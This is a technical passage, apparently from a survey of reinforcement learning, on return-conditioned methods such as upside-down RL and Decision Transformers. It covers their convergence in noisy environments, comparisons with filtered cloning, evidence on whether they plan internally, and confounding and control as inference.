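Schmidhuber proposed the relabelling loop only for deterministic environments, where an action that leads to a goal once leads to it every time, so no relabelled run reaches its goal by luck. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove that in these environments, if the starting policy tries every action, one round of exact relabelling is enough for the retrained agent to obey every achievable command it can encounter.

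Few environments are exactly deterministic, so the more useful question is what happens nearby. In the two-state task, let each action have its intended effect with probability α, which was 0.6 above. Relabelling gives a success rate of α² + (1 − α)², which falls short of the best possible rate by

(1 − α)(2α − 1)

The loss falls from 0.125 when α is 0.75 to about 0.01 when α is 0.99, and to zero when α is 1. The 2025 analysis proves a similar result in general: after any fixed number of rounds, the agent's overall rate of obeying its commands, as a function of the transition probabilities, is continuous at every deterministic environment. The agent therefore gets arbitrarily close to optimal as the environment approaches a deterministic one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proved a guarantee of this type for one round of conditioning on a fixed log.

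Later rounds are harder to analyse because the policy itself depends on the noise. If two actions are equally good without noise, a tiny amount of noise can greatly change how often the agent picks each one while barely changing the success rate. The proof avoids this problem by tracking the total probability of all the optimal actions.

For an unlimited number of rounds, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove near-optimality under either of two further assumptions: the optimal action is always unique, or runs can start from every state and command that matters. They also prove a version that needs neither assumption but mixes a small share of random actions into the policy each round. The random actions keep the loop stable, but they also prevent the agent from ever being fully optimal. The general case without random actions remains open. The practical case is open too, because the whole analysis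 assumes a finite environment, unlimited data and no approximation by a network.

This reassurance does not extend to environments that are far from deterministic. In one of the paper's examples, some transitions are random and others are impossible, and giving an impossible transition a tiny probability abruptly changes the agent's success rate.

### Retraining after every step is policy gradient

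A developer must choose how long to train on one batch of runs before collecting the next. Russo shows that this choice connects success conditioning to REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms. REINFORCE runs the current policy, estimates which small change to the network's parameters would most increase expected reward, makes that change and repeats.

Let ρ(π) be the policy's probability of success and ℓ(π) its prediction loss on the successful runs of the policy π₀ that collected the data. At the moment when training begins, π is still equal to π₀, and

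−∇ℓ(π) = ∇ρ(π) / ρ(π₀)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest increase. The left side is the direction in which supervised training moves the network. The right side is the gradient of the success rate, divided by a positive number, so it points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The first training step on successful runs is therefore a policy-gradient step.

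The two-action example confirms this. Let x be the probability of the better action, starting at 0.5. The successes contain the two actions in the proportions 0.505 and 0.495, so supervised training pushes x upwards with a slope of 0.505/0.5 − 0.495/0.5 = 0.02. The success rate, 0.505x + 0.495(1 − x), has a slope of 0.01, and dividing that slope by the current success rate of 0.5 also gives 0.02.

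The two methods diverge after the first step. If the developer keeps training on the same successes, x rises to 0.505 and stops, because the model then predicts the data as well as possible. If the developer collects new runs after every step, x keeps rising towards 1. An offline model conditioned once on success makes one limited improvement, occasionally refreshing the data produces a series of them, and refreshing it after every step is ordinary reinforcement learning by trial and error. All of these procedures use the same supervised loss, so you can't tell from the form of the loss whether a system is imitating a log or optimising its own success.

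Russo points out a practical reason to avoid the REINFORCE end. Producing and scoring runs often takes far more resources than extra training steps. Policy-gradient methods need corrections to reuse old runs, because the current policy didn't produce them. Old runs remain valid in success conditioning, because the policy that generated them defines the training target.

### What a threshold converges on

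The convergence results concern the probability of success, so if a developer defines success as a return above some threshold, the loop maximises the chance of exceeding that threshold, even if this lowers the average return.

In the gambling task, the large gamble pays 5 or −15, the small one 1 or −6, and the safe action always 1. Starting from random choices, exact repetition leads to these policies:

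| What counts as success | Policy in the limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of at least −6 | Small gamble and safe action, half the time each | −2.5 × ½ + 1 × ½ = −0.75 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | Safe action | 1 |
| Payoff of at least 5 | Large gamble | −5 |
| Faithful label | Safe action | 1 |

With the lowest threshold, the small gamble and the safe action both pass every time, so retraining never favours one over the other. With the highest, the agent chooses only the worst action after one round. With the middle threshold, the agent settles on the best action because that action also happens to be the most likely to pass. Faithful labels, which make the probability of success rise with the average return, always lead to the best action among those tried, but here the agent needs about 19 rounds to choose it 99 per cent of the time.

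Repeated retraining also magnifies a difference that was small after one round. In Russo's example with one good action and 99 volatile ones, one round at a threshold of 0.8 raises the good action's share only from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. After around ten rounds, the model would almost always choose the good action. At a threshold of 0.99, repeated retraining would instead eliminate the good action and leave the most volatile of the others.

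When a method keeps a fixed share of the best runs, the threshold for keeping a run moves as the agent changes. *Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on one such optimisation technique, gives an example in which the agent chooses between a gamble that pays 2 or −2 and a sure payment of 1. The program draws 100 samples, keeps the best ten and updates the policy to match them. About 25 of the first samples will be winning gambles, so the best ten will almost certainly all be gambles. The new policy always gambles and averages 0, and later rounds contain no sure payments to learn from.

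Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps its best episodes too, and Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues describe how this can help or hurt. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the store gradually fills with successful runs that were commanded to succeed. The method then becomes reward-weighted regression and converges. If high returns are hard to reach and failed attempts at them end badly, favouring high returns can draw the agent away from behaviour that earns moderate returns but has a better average. The delivery robot would face the second case, because its best episodes are all lucky crossings of the ford.

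### Online Decision Transformers and language models

The Online Decision Transformer (2022) applies the loop to the Decision Transformer. After the usual training on a log, the model acts with a high target return, and its new runs join the training data. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) explains that the program replaces the target returns-to-go in these runs with the returns-to-go the agent achieved, so the new data have the same form as the old. Training also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

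This is relabelling, so the method has the same difficulties in random environments as upside-down reinforcement learning. It also learns slowly about the return it is asked for. Suppose a developer asks a walking robot for a return of 120 and it earns 80. The relabelled run gives the model another example of how to earn 80, but the next attempt again asks for 120. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) traces the method's weak online improvement to targets far above the expected return. The paper adds a second training signal from TD3, an algorithm that moves the policy towards actions a learned value function rates highly. This worked surprisingly well, and in some cases the TD3 signal was effective alone.

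*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* drops the supervised loss during online training and uses policy-gradient methods like those used for language models. It must also drop relabelling, because these methods compare how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the policy that chose it. Relabelling changes the target return, which is an input to the model, after the action has been chosen, so the comparison no longer refers to the decision the agent made.

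Language-model developers more often use the filtering version. Russo cites STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the attempts that end in a correct answer. DeepSeek used the same kind of filtering to stabilise reinforcement learning for its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Filtering discards failed answers instead of relabelling them as examples for some other goal, so the relabelling counterexample doesn't apply.

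If a fixed rule checks the answers, one exact round of conditioning would be enough for every prompt the model can solve. Repetition helps because real rounds are far from exact. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer samples 16 answers, the chance that the training data will include a correct one is less than 2 per cent. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 1 in 20, the next 16 samples will have a better than even chance of including a correct answer, which the model can then learn from.

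STaR still filters reasoning only by whether the final answer is correct, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer passes as easily as a sound one. Repeated rounds of training make the model more likely to pass this check, but they improve its reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning passes more often than faulty reasoning.

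## Whether a return-conditioned model plans

A conditioned model that reaches its target by a long series of sensible actions appears to plan. Whether it does depends partly on what "planning" means, and three meanings are common:

- **External search.** A program outside the network generates candidate courses of action, compares their predicted results and picks one.
- **Internal search.** The network does something equivalent in its own computation, between receiving its input and predicting an action. A weaker version is look-ahead, in which the network represents a later state and uses it to choose the present action, without comparing alternatives.
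- **Planner-like behaviour.** The agent does what a planner would do, however it arrives at its actions.

The Trajectory Transformer uses an external beam search over predicted trajectories, which Janner and colleagues describe as a fairly simple planning algorithm. They say that the Decision Transformer uses return-conditioning "instead of planning". The beam search can easily be changed or removed without changing the network. If it looks for the most probable trajectory instead of the most rewarding one, the system imitates the logged behaviour, and if the system predicts only a single action, it is ordinary behaviour cloning.

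No separate procedure compares alternatives for the Decision Transformer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the model also does not output a complete plan at the start. It responds to each new state, but this does not show that it plans, since a thermostat also responds to changes without planning.

| | Trajectory Transformer | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| External search | Yes | No |
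| Internal search | Not shown | Not shown |
| Planner-like behaviour | Yes, with the search running | On some tasks, such as finding short paths in a small graph |

### Why prediction could reward looking ahead

Suppose a dispatcher with a map steers a robot through a warehouse whose shelves move every night, and the training log includes the map. At many junctions, the dispatcher turns left about as often as right, depending on which aisles are blocked further on. A network that uses only the robot's immediate surroundings can't predict these turns better than chance, so its average prediction loss on them is at least about log 2, or 0.69. A network that traced the route on the map could predict them almost perfectly. Training to predict actions would therefore favour look-ahead, even without an explicit planning objective.

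If the shelves never moved, the network could memorise the correct turn for each junction and destination instead of looking ahead. With 30 junctions and 30 destinations, a table of 900 entries would give the same predictions. Return conditioning adds one more input to the table, and the network can still recall which action tended to precede a given return from a given place.

The incentive to look ahead may be weak even when the shelves move. If only one step in 50 is a difficult junction, look-ahead lowers the average loss by about 0.014 per step, and a network can get the other 49 steps right without it. The Decision Transformer's loss also covers only actions, so it is not directly trained to predict their consequences. The Trajectory Transformer learns to predict states, but its search can use those predictions without the network planning internally.

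### Cloning only the best runs

If a return-conditioned model mostly reproduces what successful agents did, the simpler method of discarding the poor runs and training a model to imitate the rest should do about as well. Researchers call this method filtered behaviour cloning, or percentile cloning if it keeps a fixed share of the runs.

In the original Decision Transformer paper, Chen and colleagues found that cloning the best 10 per cent of the robot data scored 56.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. Percentile cloning did poorly on the Atari games, where the logs were small even before filtering. Conditioning has an advantage that doesn't require planning. It lets a network use every run to learn what the game looks like and how its controls work, while filtering discards most of that data.

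In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tested whether the transformer was necessary. They used a network with two hidden layers and gave it only the current state and a desired outcome. The outcome was either the average reward still to come or a goal state, such as a location in a maze. The table gives average scores over 12 robot logs, some of them recorded from random behaviour, and six AntMaze logs.

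| Method | Robot logs | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, all runs | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 56.2 | 41.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 |
| Simple network given a return | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| Simple network given a goal | – | 53.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 63.0 | 50.6 |

On the robot logs, the simple network, filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer scored within three points of each other. The simple network has two hidden layers and no memory, which gives it little capacity to search many steps ahead, so a score at this level is not evidence that a model does so.

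Janner and colleagues had attributed the Decision Transformer's failures in the mazes to a lack of complete demonstrations. But filtered cloning, which copied only the successful runs, scored 28.0 and 34.3 on the two logs from the largest maze, where the Decision Transformer scored 0.0 and 0.2. So those logs did contain successful runs worth copying, but the Decision Transformer failed to use them when conditioned on a high return. Providing the goal's location helped far more than providing a return. Emmons and colleagues suggest that spatial information helps the network generalise, though the developer has to know where the goal is to provide it.

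Emmons and colleagues also varied the target return for a walking robot whose log mixed mediocre and expert runs. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The robot walked like one group of logged agents or the other, and no target produced anything in between. They conclude that the network in effect mimics a subset of the demonstrations. A planner that could predict how each movement affected the reward could have aimed for a return between the two.

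They also found that, on a set of kitchen tasks, networks with nearly identical prediction loss on held-out data differed by a factor of up to 1.4 in the return they achieved. Accurate prediction therefore did not show how well a network would act, let alone whether it planned.

### The dispute over sparse rewards

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) reports results more favourable to the Decision Transformer. With the usual frequent rewards, CQL beat the Decision Transformer on the robot logs by 83.6 to 77.5. When the researchers moved each run's whole return to its last step, CQL fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer fell only to 76.6. On machine-generated data for two robot-arm tasks with a single reward at the end, the Decision Transformer succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per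 cent for behaviour cloning and 30 per cent for CQL.

The Decision Transformer was also more robust to bad data than CQL. Adding lower-return runs never reduced its performance, but sometimes reduced CQL's. Doubling the logs with random behaviour reduced both methods' performance by less than 10 per cent on average, though CQL's results varied much more from task to task. However, CQL needed less high-return data. It reached its best score with about 5 per cent of the highest-return runs, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20 per cent.

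The behaviour cloning in these tests copied every run, good or bad, with no information about which runs had succeeded. The Decision Transformer had that information, so its ability to handle distant rewards may not be evidence of planning.

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross made the missing comparison. They kept the experimental settings of Bhargava and colleagues and added a small network trained to imitate only successful runs, or the top 10 per cent by return in tasks with graded returns. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the same filtered data.

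| Method | Robot logs, return moved to the last step | Robot-arm tasks, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, all runs | 38.7 | 45% |
| CQL | 40.8 | 30% |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 78.2 | 89% |
| Decision Transformer, filtered data | 72.9 | 91% |

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine robot logs, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. Some of these wins were tiny, such as 111.46 to 111.37 on one Hopper log, and the Decision Transformer clearly won on another, by 73.4 to 61.1. Both methods scored far above unfiltered cloning, and that gap matters more than the three-point difference between their averages. Removing the bad runs accounts for the whole improvement of nearly 40 points over unfiltered cloning.

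Omori and colleagues explain the similarity by imagining a Decision Transformer without a return input, which would act much like an ordinary clone. When the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go stays the same throughout a run, so it only labels the whole run as good or bad. Filtering out the bad runs conveys the same information. The Decision Transformer did somewhat worse on the robot logs after filtering, which suggests that it learns something from weaker runs, though a larger network may just need more data.

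The human demonstrations in the earlier study fit this explanation. Every demonstration ends with the same fixed reward, so skilled and clumsy demonstrators get the same return. Plain behaviour cloning beat the Decision Transformer on all eight datasets, by 91.3 to 83.1 per cent on the best data and 59.5 to 52.4 on the worst. Bhargava and colleagues instead suggest that these datasets were good enough for imitation but too small for a sequence model. Cloning also held up best as the human-demonstrated tasks grew longer, so success on long tasks is not by itself evidence of planning.

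*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* includes tests on a four-legged robot with both detailed and sparse rewards. The sparse rewards were 1 for the best quarter of runs and 0 for the rest. With these rewards, on a mixture of mediocre and expert runs, the Decision Transformer scored 120.6, ahead of CQL at 103.4 and implicit Q-learning at 86.0. On two weaker logs, CQL came out slightly ahead. With the original, detailed rewards on the mixture, the Decision Transformer scored only 90.2, while implicit Q-learning scored 124.2. A planner should benefit from more information about rewards, but a model that selects among demonstrators may do better with a label that clearly separates good runs from bad ones. The study did not include filtered cloning.

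Small differences between these studies deserve little weight. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers often tune their methods with test runs in the environment, and that scores are not comparable when the amount of tuning differs. For example, CQL's published AntMaze average was 50.6, but Emmons and colleagues got 11.4 when they tried to reproduce it.

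### How the return input affects the action

Changing a network's design can show what a task requires, even though benchmark scores don't reveal what happens inside it. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that two successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them. On the delivery robot's safe road, the sequence 6, 8, 10 gives only the current target, 10, and the last two rewards, both −2. In the standard theory, past rewards add no information about the current situation beyond what past observations and actions provide, so only the latest return-to-go should matter.

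They therefore removed the returns from the transformer's input. The transformer reads the observations and actions and produces a vector x. The latest return R then rescales and shifts that vector:

γ(R) × normalised x + β(R)

A single linear layer computes γ and β from R, and a small output network turns the result into an action. The average over nine robot logs rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Most tasks improved slightly, but one Hopper log rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing redundant inputs. But hiding the old returns from an otherwise unchanged Decision Transformer never changed a score by more than 1.5 points, so the way the return enters the network seems to matter more.

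In this design, the target return affects only the rescaling and the small output network, which run after the transformer. The transformer may represent several possible futures, but it cannot search for a way to earn the requested return. High scores on these robot tasks therefore don't require a search directed by the return. An ordinary Decision Transformer receives the return earlier and could in principle use it differently.

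Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) is the most direct study of a Decision Transformer's internals. Bloom trained a very small one on a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal square while obstacles move at random. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, depending on speed. If it hits an obstacle or wall, it loses 1 point and the game ends. The network had one layer with two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Its only inputs were the current view and the target return.

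| Target return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Walks into them | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

Bloom traced these behaviours to parts of the network by replacing one part's output with its average value and seeing what changed. Without one attention head, the agent hit obstacles even at a target of 0.9. Without the other, it entered the goal from above at a target of −1. Without the layer's remaining component, a small feed-forward network, it entered the goal from the left.

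The internal vector for a high return favours moving forward over turning right, but it affects the action only if an attention head copies it to the place where the network makes its prediction. The head that handles obstacles can do this when the square ahead is empty. When an obstacle is there, the head attends to the view instead, so it doesn't copy the vector and it makes moving forward less likely. Bloom summarises the network as rules that combine a target return and a feature of the view, such as an obstacle directly ahead, to give an action, and this account doesn't involve a future position or a route.

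The absence of search here is weak evidence about larger models. A one-layer network given no history had almost no capacity to search, and the game rewards quick reactions. Bloom removed some standard components and tuned the training to make the network easier to interpret, and calls the analysis a proof of concept. Researchers later hoped to find "something akin to search" in maze tasks.

For larger models, the evidence is mostly attention maps, which show the tokens each prediction draws on. Janner and colleagues found two patterns in the Trajectory Transformer. In one, predictions relied mainly on the previous step. In the other, each number describing the robot relied on its own earlier values, and actions relied more on past actions than on past states. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that Decision Transformers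 have fewer interpretability tools than language models and examines which action tokens the attention heads favour. Such maps can't settle whether a network looks ahead, because the network can attend only to past or present tokens, but the internal vectors of any of those tokens could represent a future state.

### What would count as evidence of internal search

Success on new layouts is some evidence of planning, provided that simple rules don't solve them. In many mazes, heading towards the goal and following walls is enough. A better test would include mazes where the first correct step leads away from the goal, and would measure how performance changes with the number of steps the agent must consider. In the warehouse, a researcher could block an aisle eight junctions away and leave everything near the robot unchanged. A network that traces routes should then change its first turn,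 while one that recalls a turn for each junction and destination should make the same turn as before.

The existing results do not meet this test. The Decision Transformer found new shortest paths, but on the same graph as its training data, so it could have learned which links were useful without searching. The Trajectory Transformer reached most of its goals in unseen mazes, but it used beam search. Testing the same network without beam search would show how much of the route-finding happened inside the network.

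Success alone would still not show how the model chooses its actions, so researchers also use *probing*. They train a simple classifier to predict a fact, such as the agent's action three steps later, from the network's internal activity. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) probed language models on tasks that required picking up coloured objects in the right order, and found that the middle and upper layers encoded future decisions. It also blocked information from earlier steps to see which steps affected the final choice.

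A probe can predict a later action from a network's activations even if the network does not plan. If logged agents always turn left after entering a corridor, the probe can predict the turn from a network that only recognises the corridor. It would be stronger evidence of planning if changing the network's representation of a later step made the present action change to suit it. To show that the network searches and does not just look ahead, a researcher would also have to find the alternatives it rejected and the comparison between them.

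*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines whether a different kind of network plans when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The puzzle is a demanding test of planning because a careless push can make it impossible to solve many moves later. None of the Decision Transformer studies described here included a comparable test.

*Planning Transformer* (2024) makes the plan visible by adding tokens that represent the agent's planned path, which researchers can draw on a map of the maze. But good performance need not come from the plan. On one AntMaze log, the model scored 41 with its plans switched off, compared with 0.0 for the Decision Transformer, because it also received the goal and had better-tuned settings.

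### Learned optimisers

A *learned optimiser* is a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, using a procedure that arose in training. The Trajectory Transformer with beam search is not a learned optimiser, because programmers wrote the search. The retraining loop doesn't turn a network into a learned optimiser either, because it improves the policy from outside the network, and the result may still be a set of memorised reactions.

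The claim that prediction alone can produce a learned optimiser has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that any network that predicts actions well enough to earn high returns must contain an internal search. The benchmark results are strong evidence against this, since shallow networks and filtered cloning earned similar returns on the same tasks. The weak version, that training on prediction could produce a search if the data made one useful enough, remains plausible. Such data might resemble logs from the moving warehouse, where layouts rarely repeat, the logged agents planned their routes, and many decisions depend on distant parts of the map. The standard robot logs have none of these features, so failing to find a search in a model trained on them would not refute the weak version.

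Even a network that had learned to search might not search for the best route. It is trained to predict what the dispatcher did, so if the dispatcher preferred wide aisles to short ones, the most accurate network would find routes through wide aisles. A high target return would shift its predictions towards the choices of whichever dispatchers in the log earned higher returns.

Bloom was partly motivated by the idea that researchers could make an AI system safer by finding its internal search and changing the goal it searches for. In the small network Bloom analysed, changing the target return only switched the agent from one set of reactions to another, even though the return input looks like a convenient place to change a goal.

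## Prediction and control as different questions

An agent can act badly even when its model predicts the logged data perfectly, depending on which of the model's predictions it uses. Return conditioning uses the model to predict which action the logged agents probably took, given that they earned a high return. The agent could instead use the same model to predict the expected return after each action. That prediction depends on whether the logged agents or the new agent chooses the later actions.

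### Three questions about one log

Suppose the delivery robot can also take a third road, which runs through a market and forks halfway. The left turn leads to the customer, for a return of 8, and the right turn leads to a dead end, for 0. The safe road still earns 6. The ford is clear on half of all days. The ford road earns 9 on those days and −5 on the others, and this time the robot cannot turn back. The log contains 900 trips, 300 on each road, and the dispatcher chose both the road and the turn in the market at random.

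| Question | Safe road | Ford road | Market road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the trips that earned 9 took this road? | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ford |
| What will this road earn on average if the robot then acts like the logged ones? | 6 | 2 | 4 | Safe |
| What will it earn on average if the robot then acts as well as it can? | 6 | 2 | 8 | Market |

The same 900 records supply all of these answers. Half of the ford trips ended in a tow, and any accurate model of the log includes that fact. Asking which road produced the 9s ignores the tows, while asking for the average return counts them and so rules out the gamble. Luck therefore affects the answer because of the question asked, even when the model is accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes return conditioning in a random environment as favouring a high upper tail over a high expectation, which makes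 it a different optimisation problem.

A developer who asked for a return of exactly 8 would get the market road and the left turn, which is the best result available. But to choose a target of 8 over 9, the developer would have to know that the returns of 9 were due to luck.

The market road looks worse than the safe road if we assume that the robot will turn at random at the fork, as the logged robots did. Return conditioning involves a related mistake, called predictor-policy incoherence. To find that the market road is worth 8, a program must either let the robot practise or use dynamic programming, which works out the best turn at the fork first and then values the road assuming the robot takes that turn.

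### When the logged agents knew more

Averaging gives the right value for the ford road because the dispatcher chose at random, so the logged robots faced the same odds as any later robot will. If the dispatcher instead reads a river gauge and uses the ford only when the ford is clear, every logged ford trip earns 9. The average is then 9 too, so a robot that cannot see the gauge will take the ford every day and earn 2 on average. The gauge reading is a *confounder*, a hidden fact that affects both the logged action and its outcome.

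Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert stock trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so every trade makes a profit. A model trained on the trades and their results, but not on the information behind them, correctly predicts that the expert buys half the time and always makes a profit.

When the model chooses the trades itself, it buys or sells at random and is right half the time. Yet after each purchase it still predicts a profit with certainty, because the expert bought only when the stock was about to rise. This is an auto-suggestive delusion, like the one in the padlock game. It can also occur in text. A language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper may output "Maxwell", which then becomes part of the text it continues. Because names in its training text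 usually came from people who knew who the author was, the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

### Observing an action and taking it

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the formal account. Their own minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, but the stock trader has the same structure. If someone observes the expert buying, Bayes' rule gives

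P(rise | buy) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's probabilities of buying before a rise and before a fall. If the model buys without the expert's information, its choice has no connection with what the stock is about to do. Writing *do* for an action that the agent imposes in this way,

P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = ½

and the probability of a profit is therefore also ½. An agent should treat its own past actions as interventions of this kind, and learn about the world only from their effects.

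The log alone is not enough to tell which calculation applies. A trader so large that buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down would leave the same records, with a profit after every trade. In that case the trades cause the price changes, so an agent with the same market power would profit every time. Ortega and colleagues stress that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, meaning which quantities influence which.

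Over many steps, a delusion can outweigh the evidence against it. In another of the paper's examples, an expert plays five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best, but plays it only 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator initially gives each machine a 20 per cent chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

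- **Own choice treated as the expert's:** The choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. The odds double, so the probability rises to 33 per cent.
- **Own choice treated as an intervention:** Only the loss counts, and the probability falls to about 8 per cent.

The deluded imitator becomes more confident in a machine after losing on it. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three sample runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the imitator instead treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

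The same analysis covers return conditioning. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on the goal can give the model false information about a hidden fact. If last night's rain has already determined the state of the ford, the model treats a target return of 9 as evidence that the ford is clear, even though the developer who typed the 9 didn't know whether it was. Asking for average returns avoids this problem if the dispatcher chooses at random, but the averages are wrong if the dispatcher has seen the gauge.

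### Counterfactual teaching

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose, *counterfactual teaching*, changes how the agent trains:

1. The program draws a task with a hidden fact and shows the fact to an expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent predicts the expert's action and draws its own action from that prediction. The agent's action enters the history and affects what happens next.
3. The expert states what they would have done. Training penalises the agent for having given that action a low probability, whatever action it took itself.
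4. The agent also predicts what it will observe, and learns from what then happens, as in ordinary training.

The agent draws its actions without knowing the hidden fact, so its past actions carry no information about that fact. Training therefore teaches the agent to ignore its actions as evidence and rely on their consequences. With the slot machines, the resulting policy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

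This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to situations the agent has created. The imitation-learning algorithm DAgger has a similar requirement, but it is meant to correct errors in states the expert rarely visits, so a learner that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from it. Bias from a confounder, by contrast, remains however good the predictions are.

Ortega and colleagues left the problem open for a fixed log. If the agent buys where the logged expert sold, the record does not show what would have followed. Another record that begins with a purchase won't help, because it may come from a day when the hidden fact was different. Even a log containing every possible sequence would have this defect, so the learner needs assumptions about the confounder. The problem is smaller if the agent's observations largely reveal the hidden fact, as a camera at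 the ford would.

Douglas and colleagues showed that retraining the agent on its own runs can also remove the delusion without an expert, provided that the new data include the real outcomes. In the padlock game, the new runs recorded whether the lock had opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained only on its own text would just confirm its biases. A web page containing the guess about Maxwell, for example, doesn't record whether the guess was right.

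### Control as inference

Control as inference, which infers an agent's actions from the assumption that it behaved well, makes the effect of conditioning on success explicit. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* adds a yes-or-no variable O to each step, standing for "this step was optimal", with

P(O = yes | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive, but subtracting a constant from all of them achieves this without changing the result. Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

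p(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × exp(return)

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the factors before the exponential are the same for every possible trajectory. The most probable trajectory is therefore the one with the highest return, so inference gives the same result as planning.

In a random environment, exact inference computes the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′))

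where ordinary dynamic programming would use r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′). The exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcome. For the ford road the result is log(½e⁹ + ½e⁻⁵) ≈ 8.3, compared with 6 for the safe road. The calculation also changes the odds of a flood. Given optimality, the probability that the ford is flooded is no longer ½ but less than one in a million.

With Levine's correction, which holds the transition probabilities at their true values, the ordinary average over next states returns, and the ford road is worth 2 again. Technically, this is *variational inference*, which looks for the closest match to the ideal distribution of trajectories among those the agent could produce. The resulting policy maximises expected reward plus its own randomness, or entropy. Dividing the rewards by a number α, called the temperature, sets the balance between the two. If the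 robot has only the safe road and the ford road to choose from, it takes the ford road with these probabilities:

| Temperature α | Exact conditioning on optimality | Transition probabilities held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 40% |
| 1 | 91% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.03% |

As α falls, the corrected policy approaches ordinary control, while exact conditioning chooses the wrong road with higher probability. Exact conditioning takes less risk as α rises, but only because its choices become nearly random.

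Holding the transition probabilities fixed helps only if they are correct. Estimates from the stock trader's log would give buying a 100% chance of profit, and fixing that figure would preserve the error. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modified framework for the usual case, in which the agent must learn to control an unknown system, and relates the framework to Thompson sampling.

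### Can prediction yield control?

Actions that preceded a high return need not have caused it, as in the examples of the ford and the stock trader. But prediction can still yield control when the environment is deterministic and the agent observes everything relevant. In that case, exact conditioning reaches any target in the log.

The argument also wrongly assumes that a predictive model can only describe what other agents did. A model that predicts states and rewards can estimate the results of plans that no logged agent completed, and a search can then choose among them. The search must average over chance outcomes instead of picking the best one, and it must also handle opponents correctly. Villaflor and colleagues cite an experiment with MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. When the program treated its chess opponent as an unknown part of the environment instead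 of as a player, its performance dropped catastrophically. The model must also correctly predict what happens when the new agent acts, including after actions that are rare in the log. Given such a model, prediction and search together yield control.

A model can condition on a good outcome without also conditioning on luck. ESPER, the method from Paster and colleagues, does this by conditioning on an average return that does not depend on how chance turned out. But it does not remove delusions. In the stock trader's log, ESPER could group the runs into purchases and sales. Every run in both groups made a profit, so knowing the group would not help to predict the result, which is what ESPER's theorem requires. A model conditioned on that profit would still lose on half its trades. The theorem assumes that actions lead to the same outcomes for the new agent as in the log, and this fails if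 the logged agents acted on information that the new agent lacks.

If the logged agents relied on hidden facts, an agent cannot in general learn how to act from prediction on the log alone, because the same log is compatible with different effects of the agent's own actions. It needs something more, such as causal assumptions, an expert or a trial.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

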